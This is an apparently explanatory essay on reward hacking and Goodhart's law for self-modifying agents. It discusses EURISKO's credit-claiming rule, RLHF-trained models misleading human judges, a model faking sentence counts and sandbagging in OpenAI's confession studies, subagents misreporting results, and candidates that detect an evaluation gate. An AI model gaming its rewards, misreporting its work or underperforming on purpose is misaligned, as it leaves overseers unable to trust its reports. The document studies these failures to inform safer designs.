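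Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm on a program that searched for routes to goals in a maze. After each success, the program made the instructions it had used more likely in later searches, and the goals grew harder over time. When the program carried its learning over from one set of goals to the next, the whole sequence took 1.82 million steps without the algorithm and 0.87 million with it. At the end, 63 modifications remained with the algorithm, compared with 996 without it. In one case, the algorithm undid changes that had biased the search too strongly toward the shortest solution for the fifth goal, and the program then found the sixth goal in less time.

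However, the method uses a single history, with no parallel run to show what would have happened without the change. If the tasks become easier after a useless change, the reward rate rises and the agent keeps the change. The agent may also undo a good change if the tasks become harder. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes little sense where reward keeps falling whatever the agent does.

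In another version, the agent's instructions influence when the next evaluation happens. Schmidhuber's 2011 summary presents this as a strength, since the agent can learn to wait until its reward statistics are reliable. But the agent can also, within limits, postpone the evaluation of a bad change. The algorithm also doesn't check whether the reward reflects the intended goal, so if a delivery robot kept earning more reward by throwing parcels at the doormat, the algorithm would record that change as a lasting success.

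### Progress on a sealed audit

In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) still reward the agent for progress, but they measure it on a *sealed audit*, a fixed held-out test that the agent cannot choose, inspect or alter. They score the model by its *log loss*, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Lower is better. A model that assigned the right answer 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that assigned it 10% has a loss of 2.30.

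Let $\mathcal{E}(\theta)$ be the average audit loss of version $\theta$ of the model. The reward for the $t$-th change is the fall in that loss,

$$r_t = \mathcal{E}(\theta_{t-1}) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_t),$$

and it is negative when the loss rises. If the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.5, up to 1.8 and down to 1.2, the rewards are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6. They add up to 0.8, which is the starting loss minus the final loss. The sum telescopes in this way for any sequence of changes, so an agent's total reward always equals its improvement on the audit from start to finish.

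This version of the result assumes that the designer knows the model's average loss over every task the audit could contain. In practice the designer has a panel of $n$ sample tasks. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between the panel's figure and the true average for any model the agent could turn into. Because the sum telescopes, only the measurements of the first and last models matter, and each can be wrong by at most $\Delta$:

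$$\text{total reward} \le \text{true improvement on the audit's tasks} + 2\Delta$$

The bound does not grow with the number of changes. Mittal and Gupta had the proof assistant Lean check this argument. For the size of $\Delta$ they rely on a standard result from statistics. If the loss lies between 0 and $R$ and the agent can reach $N$ possible models, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\Delta \le R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

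Their experiments cap the loss at about 4.6 and use 512 audit items for each type of task. With 1,000 possible models and a 5% risk of error, $\ln(2N/\delta)$ is $\ln 40{,}000 \approx 10.6$, so

$$2\Delta \le 2 \times 4.6 \times \sqrt{\frac{10.6}{1024}} \approx 0.94.$$

Under this bound, the agent could collect the reward for a 0.94 fall in log loss without improving at all. A real fall of that size would mean that the model typically gives the right answer about 2.6 times as much probability as before. Allowing a million possible models instead of a thousand raises the bound only to 1.20, but reducing it to 0.1 for a thousand models takes about 45,000 items. Mittal and Gupta found that the real error shrank with panel size at about the predicted rate, and that the formula overstates the error.

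The harder problem is the size of $N$, because a neural network can reach far more than a thousand versions. If the network is flexible enough to memorise the panel, the bound is useless. Mittal and Gupta also demonstrate this danger with an attack on a reused audit.

### Three ways to be paid for nothing

The identity holds only if the designer penalizes setbacks and keeps the test fixed. A designer who rewards only improvements recreates the problem of the circling bicycle. An agent whose score swings between 60% and 70% earns 10 points on each upswing and loses nothing on the way down, so it can keep collecting reward by forgetting and relearning the same material. In Mittal and Gupta's experiment, a model that cycled in this way collected a total reward of 1.42 while its audit loss rose by 0.07 overall.

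Measuring progress on data that the agent selects is just as unsafe. The agent can train on one batch, collect the reward for improving on it, then move to another batch and forget the first without penalty. It can also work on things the audit does not cover. Mittal and Gupta construct a case with two separate skills in which the agent earns a reward at every step for one skill while it gets worse at the other, which is the only one the audit measures.

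In their experiment, progress on the agent's own data added up to between 29 and 30, while progress on the sealed audit was 0.72 to 0.74, so the agent's own data overstated progress by a factor of about 40. The larger number cannot measure overall improvement, because a model can improve by at most 4.6 on a fixed test whose loss lies between 0 and 4.6. When they biased data selection as far as possible, progress on the audit became slightly negative.

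Schmidhuber's compression reward falls between these cases. The agent selects its own data, but the compressor has to compress the entire history, so forgetting an old regularity makes the compressed history longer.

Rewarding an agent for prediction error rewards it for observing noise, even when it has nothing left to learn. A model that starts by giving heads a 90% chance has an average log loss of 1.20 on a fair coin, while the best possible model gives heads 50% and has a loss of 0.69. An agent rewarded for improvement on the sealed audit can earn at most the difference, 0.51 in total, by learning about the coin. If the reward is prediction error instead, the agent earns at least 0.69 on average for every toss it watches, with no limit on the total.

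### How much the audit reward helped

Mittal and Gupta compared these rewards in a task where a scheduler, a program that allocates training time, chose which puzzles a model should practise. In each puzzle, the model had to transform one coloured grid into another. Of the 32 puzzle families, 24 had a rule to learn and eight were random noise. Mittal and Gupta used the same scheduling algorithm with each reward, and it shifted practice towards the families that had produced high rewards. Training took 5,000 steps, and they repeated each condition 20 times.

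The experiments tested plain prediction error and two established curiosity bonuses, RND and ICM. RND rewards errors in imitating a fixed random network, and ICM rewards errors in predicting learned features of the data. The experiments also included schedules that ignored reward, and an "oracle" that knew which families were noise and never practised them. Accuracy is the share of the grids' active cells that the model got right.

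| Basis for choosing what to practise | Accuracy | Practice spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in sealed-audit loss | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| Prediction error | 33.8% | 50.4% |
| RND | 37.1% | 25.1% |
| ICM | 34.7% | 17.9% |
| Uniform random choice | 37.6% | 25.0% |
| Each family in turn | 37.1% | 25.0% |
| Oracle | 39.1% | 0% |

With the prediction-error reward, the agent spent half its practice on noise, as Schmidhuber had warned. The audit reward gave the best result apart from the oracle, but it beat uniform random choice by only 1.1 percentage points, and results under each of these two methods varied by 0.5 or 0.6 points from run to run. Even the oracle beat uniform choice by only 1.5 points, so there was little room for improvement. The audit reward also had an advantage over the other methods because its feedback came from the same kind of sealed test that produced the final grades.

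Mittal and Gupta concede that the lead in accuracy is narrow and consider the smaller share of practice spent on noise the stronger result. But ICM spent an even smaller share on noise than the audit reward and still produced a much worse model, while uniform choice spent only about three percentage points more than the audit reward. The experiment clearly shows that prediction error is a bad reward here, but it gives only modest support for rewarding an agent by audit, because choosing at random takes far fewer resources.

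### A reward for the final score

The identity holds when a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Most reinforcement learners discount later rewards, so the intermediate terms do not cancel completely. For a score where higher is better, the discounted total is a weighted average of all the later scores, with the most weight on the earliest, minus the starting score. This total cannot exceed the best score reached minus the starting score, so an agent cannot collect unlimited reward by letting its score swing. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that starts at 60 and swings between 60 and 70 forever receives about 5 points, while one that rises immediately from 60 to 70 and stays there receives 10.

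Discounting can let an agent earn a net reward for a change that eventually lowers its score. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 per step, and a change immediately raises the score from 60 to 70, but its side effects permanently lower the score to 50 after 100 steps. The agent earns a discounted reward of $10 - 0.99^{100} \times 20 \approx 2.7$ points, even though its final score is 10 points lower than when it started.

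Without discounting, the total reward is the final audit score minus a constant that the agent cannot change. The policy that maximizes this total is therefore also the best policy when the designer rewards only the final score, at the end. Rewarding progress along the way can still help the agent learn which changes worked, but it doesn't change the objective, which is a high final audit score.

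An agent rewarded for lowering its log loss can earn reward without becoming more useful. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, always with 99% confidence, and gets 70 right. Its average log loss is 1.39. If it lowers its confidence to 70% and keeps the same answers, the loss falls to 0.61 and the agent earns a reward of 0.78. Mittal and Gupta confirmed that rescaling a model's confidence changes its loss but not its accuracy. This change would improve a weather forecaster, but it wouldn't help the users of a coding agent who only run its patches.

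Sealing an audit also does not make it more complete. Sealing the Hyperagents benchmark, for example, would not have made it test for certificate checks. Mittal and Gupta's ethics statement acknowledges that the theorem does not show that the audit covers everything a deployer cares about, or that an agent that satisfies it is safe. "Goodhart-resistant" in their title thus refers to the gap between the reward and the audit, not the gap between the audit score $V$ and the true benefit $U$, which sealing leaves unchanged.

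The reward also depends on the starting score. Designers replace audits as agents outgrow them, and each new audit needs a new baseline. An agent that can tell when the baseline is being measured has a reason to do badly. If it could score 70 but scores 50, it can later earn the reward for a 20-point gain by performing as well as it already could.

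## Credit for claims and demonstrations of benefit

An agent can even more easily earn a reward for progress it never made when the reward depends on its own claims about a change or on a demonstration it prepared. A person or another model may judge whether to believe the agent, but sometimes there is no judge, only a list of credits that the agent can write to.

### A rule that took credit for discoveries

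EURISKO, the self-rewriting program from the early 1980s, gave each of its rules a score called Worth, between 0 and 1,000, based on how useful the rule had been. Other things being equal, the program ran high-scoring rules first. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, reports that H59, one of the first rules the program wrote, quickly reached nearly the highest possible score. He was excited but could not see what the rule was doing so well. After watching it closely, he found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

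Later accounts differ slightly from Lenat's. In a wiki entry by Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, the rule names itself as the creator of useful heuristics, which is EURISKO's term for its rules. In Lenat's version, it claims credit for conjectures, which are statements about the subject the program was studying. In both versions, the rule gets credit for work it did not do. Lenat gives the episode a single paragraph, so it shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

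In another of Lenat's examples, EURISKO deleted a modified rule that brought no benefit. The program gave its rules a quick test that flagged when a rule might apply and a slower test that settled whether it did. It made a looser version of a rule called H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in the quick test. The quick test then flagged the rule as relevant much more often, but the new version passed the slower test, which the edit had not changed, no more often than before, so EURISKO deleted it. No comparable check protected the list of discoverers from H59, and Lenat eventually had to prevent the rules from changing a small part of the code.

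Lenat weeded out bad rules each morning and also gave credit to "those he understood and liked". This credit was based on his approval, so a rule could gain it by being easy to like. His best-known project, designing fleets for a war game, had a second check because the fleets had to win simulated battles and then a real tournament. He credited himself with about 60% of the tournament win and the program with 40%.

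### When presentation pays better than work

A small model shows when a reward for approval favours an agent that only makes a good case for its changes. Suppose a judge pays a bonus $B$ for every change it approves, and it approves real improvements at a rate $t$ and empty changes at a rate $f$. An agent that works on a change produces a real improvement with probability $s$ and otherwise submits an empty change. An agent that only makes a good case skips the work and writes up an empty change. Let $c$ be the extra cost of working, in the same units as the bonus.

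The working agent expects to earn

$$B\,[\,st + (1-s)f\,] - c,$$

and the presenting agent expects $Bf$. Subtracting one from the other, presentation pays better when

$$c > s\,(t-f)\,B.$$

With $s = 0.2$, $t = 0.95$, $f = 0.3$ and $B = 10$, working earns an expected reward of 4.3 before subtracting the effort it takes, and presenting earns 3.0. Presenting is therefore more rewarding if the work takes effort equivalent to more than 1.3 units of reward, even though the judge recognises 95% of real improvements. The agent does not have to calculate this, because reinforcement learning strengthens whichever behaviour has earned more.

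The limit of 1.3 shrinks as improvements get harder to find. If only one attempt in fifty succeeds, it drops to 0.13. It also shrinks as the agent gets better at persuading the judge. If the judge approves 90% of empty changes, the limit is 0.1. Doubling the bonus doubles the limit, but it also doubles what the agent gains by becoming more persuasive.

In the model so far, the working agent can submit its failures as successes. An agent that withholds them earns only $stB = 1.9$, less than the 3.0 for presenting, even if nothing is deducted for the work. Withholding failures lowers this agent's reward by 2.4 per attempt.

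A penalty for claims that later prove false moves the condition. If an approved empty change comes to light with probability $d$ and then costs the agent $P$, presentation pays better when

$$c > s\,\big[(t-f)B + f d P\big].$$

With $d = 0.5$ and $P = 20$, the limit rises from 1.3 to 1.9. The expected penalty equals the bonus, so an empty change earns nothing on average, and the agent loses nothing by withholding a failure. This requires $dP$ to be at least $B$. If only one false claim in twenty is detected, the penalty has to be 200, twenty times the bonus.

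Large penalties deter real improvements as well as failed ones when an agent cannot tell its failures from its successes. With $dP = 20$, such an agent expects to lose 0.5 on each change it works on and submits, not counting the effort of the work, so its best policy is to submit nothing.

### How many accepted changes are real

Even a judge that nobody is trying to fool will accept many worthless changes if good ones are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 10% are good and the rest are worthless. If the judge approves 90% of the good changes and 10% of the worthless ones, it accepts 90 of each.

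| Good changes among 1,000 | Approval rate, good | Approval rate, worthless | Accepted, good | Accepted, worthless | Good share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The result improves a great deal if the judge approves fewer worthless changes, but hardly at all if it only stops missing good ones. Adding a second judge with the same error rates would also help. If both must approve and their mistakes are independent, 81 good changes and 9 worthless ones get through. If the second judge approves the same worthless changes as the first, all 90 get through again.

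An agent can raise its approval rate by trying again and reporting only the attempt that worked, even if it becomes no more persuasive. If the judge's verdicts on repeated attempts are independent, a worthless change with a 10% chance of approval per attempt has a 52% chance of approval within seven attempts. About 470 of the 900 worthless changes would then be accepted, and fewer than one in five accepted changes would be good.

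In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize a popular test of AI systems that write research papers, which is to submit the papers to conferences for blind review. Generating a paper costs little, so a developer can submit many and announce the acceptances without mentioning the rejections. Reviewing is also noisy. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave the same submissions to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run.

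These figures show that selective reporting would work, but they do not measure how often developers do it. The number of attempts is known in one case, where Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 submitted three manuscripts to a 2025 workshop and one scored above the acceptance threshold. A gate for self-modifications can count attempts itself if every attempt goes through it and the agent cannot test drafts on a copy of the judge.

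### Training on human approval

The model treats $f$ as fixed, but training on approval can raise it. The clearest demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), is a few years old and used small models. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training chatbots on people's preferences. Developers collect human ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model.

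One task was to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice, and the other was to write short programs. Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs for 250 questions per task, without telling them whether an output came from before or after the training. The readers had three minutes per answer, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

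| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

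Approval rose in all three set-ups while correctness barely changed. The judges did not put in less effort. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The 29.6% in the last row is close to the $f = 0.3$ of the worked example. Raising $f$ to 0.479, with everything else unchanged, lowers the cost at which presentation wins from 1.3 to 0.94.

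After training, the model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Before training, it had sometimes begun by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely more on running tests.

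Replacing argument with evidence that people can check is a much less useful remedy once the agent has learned what people usually check, as the programming task shows. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues designed the training reward to imitate this habit, and after training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test of this kind but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the program from before training passed 58.3%.

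Another remedy is to use judges that the agent did not train against, which helps when their mistakes differ from those of the judge used in training. The model misled the human judges even though it had trained only against automatic stand-ins for them. The programmers' verdicts correlated more strongly with those of their stand-in (0.59) than with the true correctness of the programs (0.49), so a trick that worked on the stand-in was likely to work on the programmers too.

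Models rewarded for true correctness gave more correct outputs than models rewarded for approval, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem appears to be the approval-based rewards, not reinforcement learning itself. But judging correctness relied on answers from people working without time limits and on large sets of tests, which take a lot of work to produce for every change an agent proposes. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activations. Their detector worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the approval-trained model.

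### Fooling a model judge and confessing to it

Language models cost less than human judges, but an agent that trains against one can learn its weaknesses. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model had to write texts with prescribed sentence lengths, for example alternating between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that was bad at counting graded the results. During training, the writing model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length. In a letter from an imaginary chef, it put "(12)" after an opening sentence that did not have twelve words. The judge became worse at spotting violations as training went on.

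The bracketed number is the simplest kind of claim of success. It adds nothing to the letter, but it gives the judge an answer to a question that is hard for it. An agent's note that "failures are down" can likewise give a ready answer to a model that reviews self-modifications.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment to test a way of rewarding honest admissions separately from answers. After answering, the model receives a prompt to write a report that lists every instruction it should have followed, assesses whether it did so, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model grades the report for honesty. That grade has no effect on the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

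This could fail if the model learns to fool the second judge too. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes 50% of the time and so earns more reward. A false denial afterwards might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but the model could instead point to the line containing the trick, which the judge can easily verify. If this convinces the judge more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than denying.

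The word-count experiment supports the argument. The same weak judge graded the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model confessed to nearly all its violations.

OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. Because this figure is a share of all cases, the share of violations that went unreported is larger. It would be 8.8% if the model broke instructions in half of the cases, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth. OpenAI attributes most of the misses to confusion, either from ambiguous instructions or from the model not noticing its mistake. It calls the work a proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

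In later tests with a somewhat improved training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say clearly that it had failed an instruction. Results varied across tests and appeared to get worse on one for *sandbagging*, which means doing badly on purpose, in this case to avoid a score that would block the model's deployment. Most of the missed cases were borderline, with the model admitting that it had given wrong answers but not stating why. A designer who rewards progress needs to know the motive, because deliberate and accidental failures at the baseline produce the same score.

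Two alternatives change where the honesty training takes place. Self-report fine-tuning trains a model to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) recounts that models trained this way also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. The paper's own method puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main work, so training the reporter cannot change how the model does that work. Confession training adjusts the same weights that produce the answers, so in theory it could make the answers worse.

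A separate reward for honesty does not change an agent's choice between work and presentation. An honest report earns the same extra amount either way, so presentation still gives the agent a higher net reward when the work takes effort worth more than $s(t-f)B$. Honest reports do give the designer information, but if the designer uses it to reject every change whose report admits a fault, an admission loses the agent the bonus, and the reward for honesty is no longer separate from the bonus. Even if no reward depends on the report, a gate that rejects versions that admit faults and keeps the others will tend to select agents that admit less.

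It is less risky to use the reports to estimate how often the gate is wrong. In the base-rate example, reports on the 180 accepted changes could show that about half were worthless, and the designers could then look for a better judge. This would work only for faults that the agent notices and is asked about. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may answer questions honestly and still say nothing about problems that nobody thought to ask about.

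### Research that the original authors rejected

Agents can also report their results candidly and still produce little of value. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data that differ from its training data. Researchers who had written each paper, and had spent months on its question, then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

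Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and access to graphics processors for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help on the research itself. The authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the papers for their choice of data and for conclusions that went beyond the evidence. The second agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

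Kirgis and colleagues went through the agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, although seven of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick or massage their results. The agents began with ambitious claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. Five times, a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) invented or misreported a result. The main agent had been told to double-check such work, and it caught all five before the final draft.

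The agents also wrote code to reproduce their results. Such code can show whether an experiment produced the reported numbers, which matters in this field because the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-rewriting coding agent, has reported made-up test results. Here the experiments did produce the reported numbers, but the authors still rejected the papers because the experiments were too weak to answer the question.

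A separate copy of the model reviewed each of the agents' drafts, seeing only the finished paper and a review form, and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections the authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more accurate but did not improve the research. They left more than half of their credit unspent. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. An agent that can choose which of several reviewers to quote has another way to report selectively, even if every quotation is accurate.

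The evidence comes from two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. When they repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, the model showed nearly all the same weaknesses. It too reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one.

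The consistent rejections do not establish that a model can judge research reliably enough for developers to train agents on its verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment cannot distinguish a discerning reviewer from one that rejects everything. In the payoff model, a judge that rejects everything has $f = 0$, which looks ideal, but also $t = 0$. Real improvements then earn no more than empty ones, and any work that takes effort is a loss. Developers need to test the judge on good papers as well as bad ones to find out which kind it is.

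## Why the gap grows as a proxy is optimised harder

A judge can do well on a sample of good and bad papers and still fail once an agent trains against it, or once a search through thousands of candidates finds the ones it misjudges most. A test score can fail in the same way. Most of the theory of how $V$ and $U$ diverge under optimisation dates from 2018 to 2024. Newer studies have extended it, and one from March 2026 argues that the gap is unavoidable.

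### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of failure. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so the highest scores are partly due to luck. An agent that rewords its standing prompt fifty times and keeps the best-scoring version will usually lose part of the gain on fresh tasks.

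*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a search leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Suppose a gate counts the tests that an agent writes for each patch, because patches with ten tests used to have fewer bugs than patches with two. The agent edits its prompt and begins to write 500 tests per patch, nearly all of them trivial. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this failure to extrapolating beyond the data, and notes that it is hard to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

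*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with the goal for some reason other than influencing it. For example, easy tasks end quickly and usually succeed, so short runs succeed more often in an agent's records. If the agent then makes itself stop after ten steps, its runs get shorter but its success rate does not improve.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. For example, a candidate might contain code that detects the gate's folder names and runs a slow, careful procedure only there, while running a fast, careless one for users.

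More test tasks would help against the lucky prompt, but not against the 500 trivial tests. To find out whether short runs cause success, a designer has to change their length and see whether the success rate changes.

### How much of a measured gain is luck

*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Let $U$ now stand for a candidate's true gain over the incumbent, and let the measured gain be $V = U + E$, where $E$ is the noise of the test. If $U$ and $E$ are independent, have normal distributions and average zero, then candidates with a measured gain of $v$ have an expected true gain of

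$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid V = v] = v \cdot \frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_U^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

where $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of the true gains and the noise.

A version that solves half of all tasks of some kind gets a score on 60 of them with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/60}$, or about 6.5 percentage points. If true gains have a spread of 1 point and the incumbent's own score is known exactly, a measured gain of 10 points implies an expected true gain of

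$$10 \times \frac{1}{1 + 6.5^2} \approx 0.23 \text{ points.}$$

The other 9.8 points are luck. The formula assumes that the average proposal does no harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a version for other averages. If the average proposal lowers true performance by 1 point, the expected true gain at a measured gain of 10 is $-1 + 11 \times 0.023 \approx -0.75$, so the gate would accept an expected loss.

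Harder selection widens the gap. The table shows what to expect from the top-scoring candidate when each candidate is tested on fresh tasks, again assuming that the average proposal does no harm.

| Candidates tested | Measured gain of the top scorer | Its expected true gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 | 0.23 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.38 | 16.1 |
| 1,000 | 21.3 | 0.49 | 20.8 |

The true gain keeps rising, though very slowly. If the noise is normal and independent, the true and measured gains stay in a fixed ratio, so the true gain cannot fall as the measured gain rises. Experiments have found declines in true gain, which need some other explanation.

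### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

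They used two methods. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, much as a gate might pick one of $n$ candidates. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both they measured optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which expresses how far the probabilities of the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed

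$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score goes on rising. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gold score of 1.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers. At $d = 4$ the score is back down to 0.8. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

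"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the shortfall in the true reward's initial slope mostly to noise, and the later decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, as the answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, the coefficient that controls this decline, so the true reward fell more gently. The larger language model did not over-optimise more than the smaller one. With 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the models reached their peak true reward at almost the same distance from their starting points, though two sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

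The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests that training a fresh proxy for each of $k$ stages would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, provided that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. The shortfall in $\alpha$ would remain. This is a calculation from the fitted curve, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

Later researchers have found the same rise and fall when a language model trains directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, according to a review in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helped, but no clean rule for how much. Aouad and colleagues supply one. The attainable gain grows roughly as

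$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that the designer allows. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

More data therefore allows only a little more optimisation. In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, if every comparison is relevant to the task, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by only 24%. They advise letting the optimisation allowance $K$ grow at the same rate as $\log M$, because a smaller allowance wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. However, their bound flattens out rather than falling, so it does not explain why true performance would fall.

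Both studies used a reward model in place of human raters, so they don't capture how people's ratings differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also expected that the models of 2022 would not manipulate the proxy, which is called adversarial Goodhart, and warned that their curves may not hold once models can.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the penalty for straying

One cause of a decline is a heavy-tailed error distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a gate scores candidates by how much faster they make a program. Genuine improvements make it up to three times faster, but a candidate that skips the computation and returns a stored answer makes it a thousand times faster. Most candidates with a measured speed-up of two may be genuine, but none with a speed-up of 100 are.

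*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the case where the proxy is the goal plus an error. When the error is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scorers, higher scores go with lower true value.

Developers commonly try to limit such failures by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from its starting point. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this can fail completely when the proxy's error has a heavy tail, because a model can keep its old behaviour almost all the time and, very rarely, produce an output with an enormous proxy reward.

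If the starting model produces such an output with probability $q$ and the trained model does so with a larger but still small probability $a$, the divergence is about $a \log(a/q)$. In the table, each change adds 10 points to the average proxy reward. The starting model produces a reward of size $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

| Reward of the rare output | Frequency after training | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
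|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 9.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

When the errors are heavy-tailed, the divergence shrinks towards zero as the rare output becomes more extreme, so even a severe penalty takes almost nothing off the model's reward. The model's average true benefit barely changes, because it behaves as before in all but one case in 100,000. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true benefit, the penalty works, and true benefit rises as the developer relaxes it, without limit if the task allows.

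In experiments by Gao and colleagues, explicitly penalising the model's distance from its starting point helped little. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was like stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. Most samples looked light-tailed, though one, from random text, was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found nothing a model could exploit at low divergence. Producing the best string 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 and add less than 0.03 points of reward. The apparent lack of heavy tails may partly explain why training on human feedback had succeeded up to then. Rewards based on speed-ups or profits can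 have heavy tails, unlike a score limited to between 0 and 100.

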